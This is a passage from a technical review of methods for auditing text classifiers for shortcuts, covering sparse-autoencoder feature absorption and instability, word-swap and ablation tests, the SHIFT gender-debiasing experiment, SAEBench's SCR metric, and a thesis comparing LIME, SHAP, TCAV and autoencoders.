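The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a layer represents "woman's name" by a direction *w*₁ and "Lily" by *w*₂, both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is *w*₁ for "Mary" and *w*₁ + *w*₂ for "Lily". An autoencoder with one feature for each direction uses both to rebuild "Lily", with values of 1 and 1 and a penalty of 2α. If the "Lily" feature instead has the direction (*w*₁ + *w*₂)/√2, it can rebuild "Lily" alone with a value of √2, and the penalty falls to 1.41α. The encoder can keep the general feature inactive on "Lily" by taking the dot product of the activation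 with *w*₁ − *w*₂, which gives 1 for "Mary" and 0 for "Lily". Both autoencoders reconstruct the activations perfectly, so training favours the second, which has the lower penalty but whose "woman's name" feature misses "Lily".

The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, rising with the autoencoder's width and sparsity. An auditor who finds a feature for directors' names should therefore test it on a list of directors. If the feature doesn't activate on "Spielberg", switching it off won't show how that name affects the label.

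The same review partly defends autoencoders by noting that researchers measure absorption against directions trained to match human-chosen categories. An autoencoder whose features don't match those categories may still describe the model correctly, if the model itself treats "Lily" differently from other names.

Features can also merge concepts. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the pressure for sparsity encourages using one feature for two things that often occur together. This is a particular risk with shortcuts. If Morgan Freeman's name appears only in favourable reviews, one feature might represent both his name and praise. Testing on texts that separate the two, such as hostile reviews of his films, would reveal this.

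Researchers have proposed new training methods to address these problems. *C²R* (2026), for example, adds a penalty for spreading one concept over several features. But no training loss can guarantee that the features match the categories an auditor has in mind.

### Features that differ between training runs

An autoencoder starts from random weights, and different starting weights lead to different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed. They paired the features of the two runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder vectors and between the two decoder vectors. For a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, 42% of about 33,000 features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 features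 were shared. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a run appeared in no other run.

Even a readable feature can be missing from another run. One run on Pythia had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its name scored 0.87 out of 1 on detection. The closest match in the other run responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. An auditor with only the second autoencoder would not have known that a feature was missing.

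Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a similar direction. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other runs. This is better than Paulo and Belrose's result, but the two studies used different models and widths, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoder vectors.

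The design of the autoencoder makes a large difference:

| Type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The old ReLU design is by far the most stable but reconstructs activations less accurately. JumpReLU is a reasonable compromise, at least on this model. Longer training helps only up to a point, and with TopK the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

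Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable features matter less than stable ones. Removing unstable features hurt the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them to allow for their lower frequency. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of activation space in every run, so different runs may represent the same information along different axes.

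Unstable features can still matter for finding shortcuts. They are rarer than stable ones and more often respond to surface patterns such as capital letters, punctuation and parts of words. The explanations of 39% of them mention a substring, compared with 11% for stable features. Many shortcuts are surface patterns of this kind, such as a news agency's abbreviation or a header word. A feature with little effect on average can still decide the label of the few texts in which it is active.

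The practical solution is to train several autoencoders and collect the suspicious features from all of them. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a particular cue, five independent runs have an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding it at least once. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from the features that reappeared most often, and these were more stable with no loss in explained variance. This method helps describe the classifier's global behaviour, but it could discard rare cues.

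Small autoencoders may learn more stable features. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) trained one with only 15 features on sentences from a reasoning model, and on average 93.3% of the features matched between five runs. Le Bail and colleagues also report just 20 features for ClassifSAE, but they selected them from a much wider autoencoder and used one seed. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) got nearly identical overall results from three different starting points, although the individual features differed. An auditor needs the individual features, though, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting feature stability along with the reconstruction error.

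### Readable features from models that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues tested whether readable features prove that a model has learned the concepts they seem to represent. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized weights. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters then named 100 features from each autoencoder. In many settings, especially with the larger models, names for the random models' features scored about as well on the fuzzing test as names for the trained models' features.

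This is probably because language already has a sparse structure. A network with random weights still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an autoencoder can learn a feature for that word and a language model can name it. In a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to about chance.

The features differed in complexity, however. Heap and colleagues measured this by the entropy of the tokens that activate each feature, which is low when only a few different tokens do so. Entropy tended to be lower for random models than for trained ones, and it rose in later layers only in trained models. They stress that autoencoders may well capture more from a trained model than from a random one, but argue that average readability scores don't prove it.

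Stability is a better test than the scores given to feature names. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, but many names still got high scores.

Other researchers have randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders whose encoder or decoder kept its random starting weights did only modestly worse than fully trained ones on several standard measures. When the task was to predict a property of a text from five features, the gap was 3% to 8%. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) applied this check to its own method for detecting whether a model had been fine-tuned. The one set of random directions it tried detected the change about as well as the trained features, so the paper no longer presents the result as evidence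 about those features.

These findings matter here because many shortcuts are single words or short strings, which even a random network represents. A clear feature for "AFP" shows that the news items contain this abbreviation, but the feature could be just as clear in a classifier that ignores it. If an auditor has planted a shortcut, she can train a second autoencoder on the control model and compare how the matching features relate to the predictions. In a real audit she has no control model, but she can repeat the whole procedure on a copy of the classifier with random weights. If a feature's only strength is that it is easy to name, the random copy will often have an equally readable counterpart.

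## Confirming that the classifier relies on a suspected shortcut

The techniques described so far give an auditor candidate shortcuts, such as the name "Spielberg", formal language or a feature for "AFP", but none reliably shows that the classifier uses them. Word counts and feature rankings show only which cues accompany a label. Attribution scores depend on a baseline or on texts with missing words, and a CAV's direction may mix several concepts.

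A researcher can test a suspected shortcut in five ways, listed here from weakest to strongest: delete the suspected words, replace them with others while keeping the rest of the text the same, measure accuracy on texts where the shortcut and the label disagree, switch off a direction or feature inside the classifier, or retrain the classifier on data without the correlation. The stronger tests cover more of the classifier's behaviour, but they take more work and change more things at once, so the weaker tests are still needed.

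### Deleting and swapping words

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "Spielberg has made a warm, funny film" a 0.88 probability of being positive, and the probability falls to 0.80 when the auditor deletes "Spielberg". The output depends on the word in this text, but the drop may have occurred because the deletion left the sentence without a subject. If the probability had stayed the same, another cue in the text could have hidden the effect of the name. Deletion also can't distinguish shortcuts from good evidence, because deleting "funny" would lower the probability too. However, a program can delete thousands of words in turn without anyone having to think of replacements.

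Swapping the name for another director's keeps the sentence natural. CEBaB uses similar edits, which change one aspect of a restaurant review. Any change of name may shift the output a little, so the auditor needs to look for a consistent direction. If she swaps "Spielberg" in 300 reviews and 16 labels change, 14 of them from positive to negative, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a split at least this uneven would occur 0.4% of the time if the swap had no consistent effect. As a control, she can swap two directors' names that she doesn't suspect of being shortcuts, which should produce a roughly even split.

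A successful swap test proves that the classifier treats the two names differently in these texts, but it doesn't show how much this matters overall. If 60 of 10,000 reviews mention Spielberg and swapping the name would change the predicted label for 5% of those, the swap would change about three predictions.

The choice of replacement can also hide a shortcut. If the classifier favours every famous director, swapping Spielberg for Scorsese won't change its prediction, so she should also try an invented name. If the suspected shortcut is a style, there is no single word to swap, so she needs rewritten texts, which require the same checks as planted styles.

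### Accuracy where the shortcut and the label disagree

If the classifier treats "Spielberg" as a sign of a positive review, it should make unusually many mistakes on negative reviews that mention him. This test uses real, unedited texts and shows whether relying on the name causes errors.

Overall accuracy rarely reveals such errors. A classifier might get 95% of all reviews right but only 60% of this group. If the group makes up 0.2% of the test set, the extra mistakes lower overall accuracy by only 0.07 percentage points. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test data often contain the same correlation as the training data, so a model that uses a shortcut keeps scoring well.

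Their study of images also found that having too few examples from the rare groups made choosing between models unreliable. The film reviews would have the same problem. With 20 negative reviews that mention Spielberg, a measured accuracy of 60% has a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78%.

Low accuracy in a group doesn't prove that the cue is responsible. Negative reviews of Spielberg's films may be milder than other negative reviews and therefore harder to classify. The auditor can check by replacing the name in the same reviews. If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the name was causing most of the mistakes. If it stays at 60%, the reviews are probably difficult to classify even without the name. Group accuracy is better evidence of harm than swapping the name, but weaker evidence of cause, so the two tests work best together.

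### Switching off a direction or a feature

Ablation can test cues that aren't tied to particular words, such as formality. To remove a direction *v* of length 1 from an activation *h*, the auditor subtracts the part of *h* that lies along it:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*.

To switch off feature *i* of a sparse autoencoder, she subtracts its contribution, which is its value *zᵢ* times its decoder direction *dᵢ*:

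*h*′ = *h* − *zᵢ* *dᵢ*.

This leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder can't reconstruct. If she passed on the reconstructed activation instead, the reconstruction error alone would change some labels, and she might attribute those changes to the feature.

Suppose the output layer applies its weights *w* directly to the activation, the feature has a value of 2, and *w* · *d* is 0.7. Switching the feature off lowers the logit by 1.4. For a review with a logit of 2, the probability would fall from 0.88 to 0.65.

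A change like this proves that the output depends on whatever the direction carries, which may not be formality alone. The altered activation may also be unlike any that a real text produces. Ablating attention heads, which weakened the influence of actors' names in GPT-2, has the same limits.

Measuring accuracy separately for each group of reviews makes the result easier to interpret. If the classifier treats formality as a sign of a positive review, switching off the suspected direction should raise accuracy on formal negative reviews and casual positive ones. General damage to the classifier would be unlikely to improve accuracy on both groups.

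### Retraining without the correlation

The auditor can also change the training data so that the cue and the label are independent, train a new classifier on it, and repeat the swaps. If the name no longer affects the predictions, the correlation in the original data was probably the cause. This is the strongest evidence about where a shortcut came from, but it concerns the new classifier, not the one she is auditing.

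Two classifiers trained on the same data with different random seeds can behave differently, especially on small groups, so she needs several runs with each version of the data. If she has to discard texts to break the correlation, she should also discard the same number from each class at random for the control runs. Otherwise, the smaller training set could explain the change.

A classifier may rely on a director's name even if balancing the labelled examples does not remove the effect. The language model may already associate the name with praise from its pretraining.

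### Matching the control words for frequency

Suppose an auditor wants to test 50 suspicious words at once. She deletes them from 10,000 reviews, counts how many predicted labels change, and compares the result with deleting 50 words chosen at random from the vocabulary. This is a weak control because most words in a vocabulary are rare, so deleting the random words probably alters few of the reviews.

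Suppose each suspicious word occurs once in each of 400 reviews, each random word occurs once in each of five reviews, and the words occur independently. Suppose also that none of the 100 words matters to the classifier, but each deletion has a 1% chance of changing the label because it damages the text.

| Words deleted | Reviews that lose at least one word | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 suspicious words, 400 reviews each | 87% | 198 |
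| 50 random rare words, 5 reviews each | 2.5% | 2 or 3 |
| 50 control words, 400 reviews each | 87% | 198 |

The comparison with rare words suggests that the suspicious words have about 80 times the effect, although neither list has any influence beyond the damage done by removing words. Counting only the reviews that lost a word doesn't fully solve the problem. The rate would still be 2.3% for the suspicious words and 1.0% for the rare ones, because the affected reviews lose an average of 2.3 suspicious words but only one rare word.

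The fix is to pair each suspicious word with a control word that occurs in about as many reviews, and about as often within them. Removing either list then disrupts the reviews equally, so any remaining difference comes from the words themselves. The control words should also be of the same kind. If the suspicious words are surnames, the controls should be other surnames rather than common adjectives like "terrific", which legitimately affect the label.

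One control list could be unusual by chance, so she should draw many. If *r* of *R* matched lists change at least as many labels as the suspicious list, then

*p* = (1 + *r*) / (1 + *R*).

For example, if the suspicious words change 600 labels and none of 199 matched lists changes that many, *p* is 1/200, or 0.005.

Ablation needs the same precaution. A random direction in a 768-dimensional layer accounts on average for about 0.13% of the total variation in the activations, while a direction for formality might account for 5%. Removing the random direction therefore changes the activations much less. A better control is a direction for a harmless concept that accounts for about as much variation as the formality direction. When features are ablated, the control features should be active in a similar share of texts to the suspected feature and have similar values.

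### SHIFT: removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) combined ablation with group accuracy in a method called SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). They tested it on a classifier trained to separate professors from nurses using biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every training example right by using gender alone, and nothing in the data indicated whether profession or gender was the right cue.

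The classifier was small. It averaged the activations from the second-to-last layer of the language model Pythia-70M over all tokens, and a linear output layer turned the average into a label. The researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the combined activations of each layer. They then took these steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's loss on the biased training data, and keep those above a threshold. This left 67 features.
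2. Read examples of general web and book text that activate each feature, along with the tokens whose probabilities change most when it is switched off. A person decides whether the feature is relevant to the profession.
3. Switch off the irrelevant features. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 to be irrelevant.
4. Optionally, retrain the output layer on the same biased data with those features still off.

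The ranking in step 1 uses effects instead of associations. For a feature with value *z*, the effect on the loss *m* is

IE = *m*(feature set to 0) − *m*(feature left as it is).

A positive value means the feature helps the classifier get the training labels right. Computing the value exactly requires a separate run for every feature. A faster estimate is −*z* · ∂*m*/∂*z*, which is gradient times input with the sign reversed. Marks and colleagues found that this estimate sometimes underestimates effects in early layers, so they averaged the gradient over ten points between the feature's value and zero, as integrated gradients does. They added up each feature's effects over all tokens in a biography and averaged the totals over biographies.

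Unlike SAEfarer's ranking, this one leaves out features that merely accompany a label, because they have no effect. But gender and profession both help on the biased data, so the ranking can't separate them and a person has to read the features. The researchers switched off a feature that responds to female-related words in women's biographies and promotes "husband" and "née", and kept one that responds to "RN" and "nurse".

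### What changed after the ablation

The researchers tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. They measured how often its output matched the profession (*P*) and how often the same output matched the gender (*G*). A classifier that ignored gender would have a *G* of 50%.

These two numbers also reveal the average accuracy on the groups that follow the training pattern (*A*) and on the groups that contradict it (*D*). In the contradicting groups, a wrong answer about the profession is a right answer about gender, so *P* = (*A* + *D*)/2 and *G* = (*A* + 1 − *D*)/2. Therefore

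*A* = *P* + *G* − ½ and *D* = *P* − *G* + ½.

The table adds these values to the published results.

| Classifier | Profession (*P*) | Gender (*G*) | Follows the pattern (*A*) | Contradicts it (*D*) | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 93.4% | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons switched off, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 98.7% | 52.3% | 41.5% |
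| 55 features switched off, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 92.8% | 84.2% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% | 91.9% |

The original classifier got about three quarters of the male nurses and female professors wrong. SHIFT raised accuracy on these two groups by 60 points, to 84.5%, without using new labels. Damage to the classifier alone can't explain this rise, because it would push accuracy towards 50%. This is good evidence that the classifier had relied on gender and that the ablated features carried much of the gender information it used.

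The baselines help explain why. The concept bottleneck method lets the classifier see only how similar a biography is to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". This reduces its use of gender, but by less than SHIFT does. Switching off 55 neurons was less effective, even though the researchers chose them using gender labels from the balanced set. They also tried SHIFT on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

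Marks and colleagues conclude that choosing features by human judgement worked as well as choosing them with gender labels, and the first two columns support this. But the worst-group figure of 62.9% for the label-based choice looks wrong. If one of the two contradicting groups were at 62.9%, the other would have to be above 100% for them to average 84.2%, so SHIFT's apparent advantage in that column is not reliable.

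None of the experiment's baselines switches off 55 random features matched for frequency and effect, so we can't tell how much the choice of these particular features mattered. The researchers also knew that gender was the unwanted cue when they judged the features, and an auditor who didn't know might have hesitated over some of the 55. The study covers only one pair of professions and a very small language model.

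### From SHIFT to a benchmark

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test of sparse autoencoders by replacing the human judge with a language model, which rated how closely each feature was related to gender and to profession. The model's ratings agreed moderately with the researchers' own labels, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Test scores with and without the model's ratings correlated at 0.81, which suggested that the test could work without them.

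Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a collection of eight tests for sparse autoencoders, use the version without a judge. It is called spurious correlation removal, or SCR. It uses four pairs of professions with gender as the shortcut, and four pairs of Amazon product categories with the sentiment of the review as the shortcut. For each pair, the test trains a linear classifier on data where the shortcut and the label always agree. It then trains another linear classifier to predict the shortcut itself, and uses that one to rank the features. The original SCR paper gives the score of a feature as

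(*d* · *w*) · (mean value with the concept − mean value without it),

where *d* is the feature's decoder direction and *w* the weights of the classifier for the shortcut. Suppose a feature for "she" has *d* · *w* = 0.4 and an average value of 1.5 in women's biographies and 0.5 in men's. Its score is 0.4. A feature for commas with *d* · *w* = 0.9 and the same average in both groups scores 0, however often it is active.

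The test switches off the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, and measures the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained for the right label − accuracy before).

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses the same test and explains that a score of 1 means the ablation recovers all the accuracy lost to the shortcut, while 0 means it recovers none. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

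SCR solves an easier problem than SHIFT did, because it needs labels for the shortcut. An auditor can therefore use it only for a cue she already suspects. With those labels, SCR can rank features without anyone having to interpret them.

Karvonen and colleagues used *SAEBench* to evaluate over 200 autoencoders. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn general and specific features in nested groups, had the best SCR scores. For most other designs, scores fell as the autoencoders got wider, and the researchers suspect that feature splitting is the cause. The Matryoshka design showed no advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M.

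More recent evidence casts doubt on these rankings. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the test five times on the same autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, with a different random seed each time. Switching off ten features gave an average score of 0.17, and two autoencoders' scores would have to differ by at least 0.03 for a single run of each to reliably tell them apart. Switching off 500 features gave an average of 0.35 and raised that minimum difference to 0.09.

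Chanin also found that the score fell during training with 500 features switched off, and with ten it fell for two of the four autoencoders. This contradicts the 2024 study, in which scores rose during training. On artificial data where the right features are known, better autoencoders tended to score lower when the test switched off many features. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use SCR to compare autoencoders.

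Ablation can still be useful for an audit despite this criticism. SCR measures how good an autoencoder is, using a classifier already known to be biased, while an auditor wants to find out whether the classifier is biased. But a weak effect may be due to the autoencoder, so a score of 0.17 doesn't show that the shortcut explains only 17% of the errors.

### Suppressing a shortcut with 50 labelled images

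*Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros et al., 2026) tested how few labels such an ablation needs, using images rather than text. In one dataset, the task is to recognise malignant skin lesions, and the shortcut is a coloured bandage that appears in 50% of benign images but only 0.5% of malignant ones. In the other, the task is to separate waterbirds from landbirds, and the shortcut is the background, which matches the bird in 95% of training images.

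The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations from the second-to-last layer. They calculated the correlation between each feature's value and the presence of the shortcut, then switched off the 1% of features with the highest correlation, without changing the classifier.

In the version with the fewest labels, they used 25 images with the shortcut and 25 without it, all from a single class. If all 50 images show benign lesions, for example, a feature can't correlate with the bandage merely because it represents the diagnosis.

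The table shows accuracy on the worst group. The two rival methods retrain on a balanced set of 100 images, 25 from each of the four groups. Deep feature reweighting retrains only the last layer.

| Dataset and network | Before | Features off, 50 labels | Deep feature reweighting, 100 labels | Group subsampling, 100 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 51.6% | 47.0% | 45.2% |
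| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5% | 74.3% | 20.6% | 27.7% |
| Birds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 45.6% | 58.4% | 53.1% |
| Birds, ResNet50 | 67.9% | 81.8% | 78.4% | 59.0% |

The ablation improved all four classifiers, and for three of them it did better than both alternatives while using half the labels. Retraining worked better for AlexNet on the bird images, and the gap widened with more labels. With 200 images per group, subsampling reached 72.1%, compared with 50.3% for the ablation.

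Ahsan and colleagues rank features by correlation rather than by effect on the output, so some of the features they switch off may have no effect. Small samples make this more likely. With 50 examples, about 1% of unrelated features would have a correlation above 0.33 by chance, assuming roughly normal values. In an autoencoder with 6,144 features, that is about 61, as many as the method switches off.

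Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers switched off the first few features, then stayed about the same until they had switched off more than 70% of all features. They take this as a sign that the shortcut and the legitimate evidence are cleanly separated, but it could also mean that most features hardly matter to these classifiers. The study reports no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would help to decide between the two explanations.

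An auditor could try the method on 25 formal and 25 casual reviews, all positive. She should then rank the selected features by their effect on the output and test the ablation on separate reviews whose formality would predict the wrong label.

### When other parts of the classifier compensate

Ablating a feature can leave the prediction unchanged even though the classifier relies on the cue. A biography reveals gender through pronouns, first names and words like "husband", and each may have its own feature. If the auditor switches off only the pronoun feature, the others may be enough to keep the prediction the same.

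Absorption causes the same problem within a single concept. Karvonen and colleagues found many cases in which the main feature for a concept was only weakly active and several other features compensated. Later layers can also recover the information from another token or component that the ablation didn't change. The classifier may therefore still rely on the shortcut even if the ablation fails to show it.

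The auditor can check for compensation by switching off the 5, 10, 20 and then 50 highest-ranked features and seeing whether the gender accuracy *G* keeps falling. She can also train a new linear classifier to predict gender from the altered activations. If it succeeds, the activations still contain gender information, although the original classifier may not be using it.

Retraining the output layer after the ablation is a harder test because it gives the classifier a chance to relearn the shortcut. Marks and colleagues did this with the original biased data, in which gender still predicted every label. The gender accuracy fell slightly, from 54% to 52%, so the classifier apparently could not easily recover gender from the remaining activations.

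### Checking for damage to legitimate behaviour

Switching off features can also remove information that the classifier should use. SCR depends on accuracy on balanced data, which can be low either because of this damage or because the shortcut is still active. Switching off 55 neurons in the profession classifier gave an accuracy of 75.5% because the classifier still followed gender. It got 98.7% right where gender matched the training pattern and 52.3% where it didn't. Another ablation might give 75.5% in both groups, which would mean that gender no longer mattered but the classifier had become worse at recognising professions. Both ablations would have an SCR score of 0.44.

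An auditor should therefore report accuracy separately for each group and expect it to fall on texts where the shortcut used to help. With SHIFT, accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.3% to 92.5%, but the classifier trained on balanced data got 92.4% there. A classifier that stops using gender would be expected to lose about this much, so the drop isn't evidence of damage. SHIFT still did worse on the groups that contradict the shortcut, reaching 84.5% before retraining, compared with 93.6% for the classifier trained on balanced data.

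An auditor can also check texts without the cue. If she switches off a feature for "Spielberg", reviews that don't mention him should keep their labels. Every text has some level of formality, so to check a formality direction she can use pairs of reviews that are equally formal but differ in sentiment. If removing the direction makes the classifier worse at telling the two reviews in each pair apart, and matched control ablations don't have the same effect, the direction also carried sentiment.

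## Running all the techniques on the same classifiers

An auditor who knows how to confirm a shortcut still has to choose a technique to find possible shortcuts. Separate studies of LIME, TCAV and sparse autoencoders don't show which is best, because they used different classifiers and measures of success. For a master's thesis completed at the Politecnico di Torino in December 2025, Marmello ran LIME, SHAP, TCAV and sparse autoencoders on the same two classifiers and compared what they revealed about shortcuts and global behaviour. He concludes that the autoencoders did best. The thesis is not peer reviewed, and its experiments support only part of this conclusion.

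### A strong classifier and a weak one

Both classifiers belong to the RoBERTa family. The stronger one has six layers and identifies whether a piece of code is written in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python or Ruby, with accuracy above 0.999. The weaker one has twelve layers and assigns HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a web server, to one of 21 labels, most of which are types of attack.

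The weaker classifier's training data are private and very uneven, with 166,359 examples of code execution but 72 of trojans. For testing, Marmello had Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 write artificial requests, and he checked the labels by hand. He stopped at 258 because further attempts produced repeats or badly formatted requests. The classifier did poorly on these requests and put 96% of them into five classes.

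Poor accuracy on the test set could come from a shortcut, overlapping labels or classes missing from the training data. The class "Injection" can include code execution and cross-site scripting (XSS), which also have their own classes. Another 47 test requests are labelled adware, spyware or ransomware, and the published training counts include no examples of these. Those counts may be incomplete, though, because they also omit the class "Other", which the classifier often predicts.

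### One word can decide a label

LIME and SHAP worked well on single texts. On a short handwritten Python function, LIME gave the highest score to "def", the word that begins a function definition. On a Java version of the same function, it picked "println", "void" and "public". Marmello then tried to mislead the classifier by using one language's keywords in another language's code. In a Python function, he named a variable "end", the word that closes a block of code in Ruby, and both methods identified it as the main evidence for Ruby. SHAP also scored the punctuation and counted "():" as evidence against Ruby, though too weak to outweigh "end".

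In real functions from the test set, keywords still scored highest, but only slightly above other words. Marmello also noticed that replacing tabs with four spaces sometimes changed the prediction substantially. This may be the best candidate for a shortcut in the stronger classifier. Go's standard formatter indents with tabs and Python's style guide recommends four spaces, so indentation can predict the language without defining it. He found this by editing code, and the later analyses don't follow it up.

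The web classifier also depended on single words. One request's true label was remote file inclusion, which makes a server load a file from elsewhere, but the classifier labelled it as directory traversal, an attempt to reach files outside the permitted folder. LIME and SHAP both gave "filename" a high score, and deleting that word changed the label to "Other". For another request, LIME attributed the label "Code-execution" almost entirely to "php", a word that shows only that the request involves a PHP file.

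### Averages dominated by rare words

To describe global behaviour, Marmello averaged each word's scores over 360 functions, 60 for each language. The table shows the top words in each list.

| Language | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Go | "MockTracer" 0.13, "matchers" 0.09 | "funcMap" 0.27, "func" 0.23 |
| Java | "rgbs" 0.24, "double" 0.23 | "StrokeStringAt" 0.27, "RegisterExtractor" 0.25 |
| JavaScript | "var" 0.07, "newSlots" 0.05 | "noinfo" 0.21, "UsabillaBridge" 0.19 |
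| PHP | "string_arr…" 0.02, "alpha" 0.01 | "listCampaigns" 0.15, a string of punctuation 0.10 |
| Python | "scores" 0.08, "score" 0.06 | two strings of punctuation 0.09 and 0.08, "def" 0.08 |
| Ruby | "md" 0.21, "to_i" 0.05 | "end" 0.14, "<<-" 0.12 |

Most of these words are names that a programmer chose for a single function. Even "double", a Java keyword, occurred only once in the 360 functions. "GomegaMatcher", a name from a Go testing library, is on LIME's list for Go but on SHAP's list for Java, so either the averages are unstable or an entry is in the wrong place.

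The lists for web attacks look more sensible. LIME's top words include "27whoami" for injection (0.84), "alert" for XSS (0.51) and "filename" for directory traversal (0.46). The "27" is left over from "%27", the code for an apostrophe in a web address, and "whoami" is a command that reveals the current user's name. For classes that the classifier rarely predicts, all the averages are close to zero.

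Marmello attributes the better lists to the small, uneven test set. The word "hacker", with or without a leftover "20" from an encoded space, is among LIME's top three for 8 of the 18 classes shown. Real attackers have little reason to write "hacker" in a request, so the word probably reflects how language models depict attacks, which supports his doubts.

### No reliable concept directions

For TCAV, Marmello tested general concepts, such as comments in code or IP addresses in requests, and concepts tied to one class, such as PHP function declarations. He wanted to use the activations of every token, not just the summary marker, so he needed a way to handle texts of different lengths. He tried cutting every text to the length of the longest concept example, padding every text to the maximum length that the model accepts, and averaging over the tokens. He repeated each test 30 times and accepted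 a CAV only if its scores differed from those of a random baseline with *p* below 0.0001. (The appendix gives 0.001.)

With cutting or padding, no CAV passed the test for any class in either classifier. Averaging produced some significant CAVs, but their scores were less consistent. The middle half of the scores spanned about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One failed concept would have looked convincing without the test. With padding, PHP function declarations scored close to 1 for the PHP class in every layer and every run. A score this consistent almost certainly failed because the random baseline also scored high.

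Marmello then examined the significant CAVs token by token, expecting tokens that express a concept to score highest. For the concept of comments, the five highest-scoring tokens in layer 4 were a full stop, a closing bracket, "finalize", a space and the end-of-text marker. None of these came from a comment. He concludes that TCAV doesn't suit language tasks.

### Keywords in the autoencoder features

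Marmello trained autoencoders of six widths, from 768 to 24,576 features, on four layers of the code classifier and seven of the web classifier. He reports 55 autoencoders, although six widths on eleven layers would make 66.

He searched for meaningful features in several ways. He ranked them by average activation for each class and found one clear feature for XSS. The top feature for Ruby had an average activation of 1.31, far above the next at 0.23, but it responded to so many different tokens that he found it hard to interpret. Another feature was among the top three for eight of the ten attack classes in his table, so it was little help in explaining any one of them. He also clustered the features' directions, which produced some groups of related tokens but no dependable way to find more.

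A filter borrowed from document search, called TF-IDF, worked better. It multiplies a feature's activation on a token by

log((*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1)) + 1,

where *N* is the number of tokens in the data and *n* the number on which the feature is active. Among 10,000 tokens, a feature active on 10 of them gets a factor of 7.8, while one active on half of them gets 1.7. The filter therefore favours features that respond to a few particular tokens. For code, the highest-ranked tokens repeatedly included "func", "def", "protected" and "public". For web requests, fragments of SQL injection, which smuggles commands into a database query, appeared from layer 8 onwards but not in layers 6 and 7.

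Marmello chose four features for a final test:

- one for "protected", "public" and "private"
- one for "throw" and "raise"
- one for the numbers "01" to "08"
- one for fragments of SQL injection

For each feature, he deleted up to 50 of the tokens that activated it most and counted how many predictions changed. This changed more predictions than deleting random tokens did. However, the features also responded to tokens that these descriptions leave out. The one for "throw" and "raise" also responded to "end" and "def", and deleting its tokens had a large effect on Ruby. The number feature also responded to "boot", "echo" and "src", which influenced the label for code execution.

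### The verdict

The thesis ends with this assessment:

| Technique | Strengths | Limitations | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and SHAP | Clear explanations of single texts; influential tokens are easy to identify | Little help with the whole model; detect bias only in unbalanced models | Useful locally, not for global behaviour |
| TCAV | Works with concepts that people define | Did not learn meaningful concepts or identify relevant tokens | Ineffective for global behaviour |
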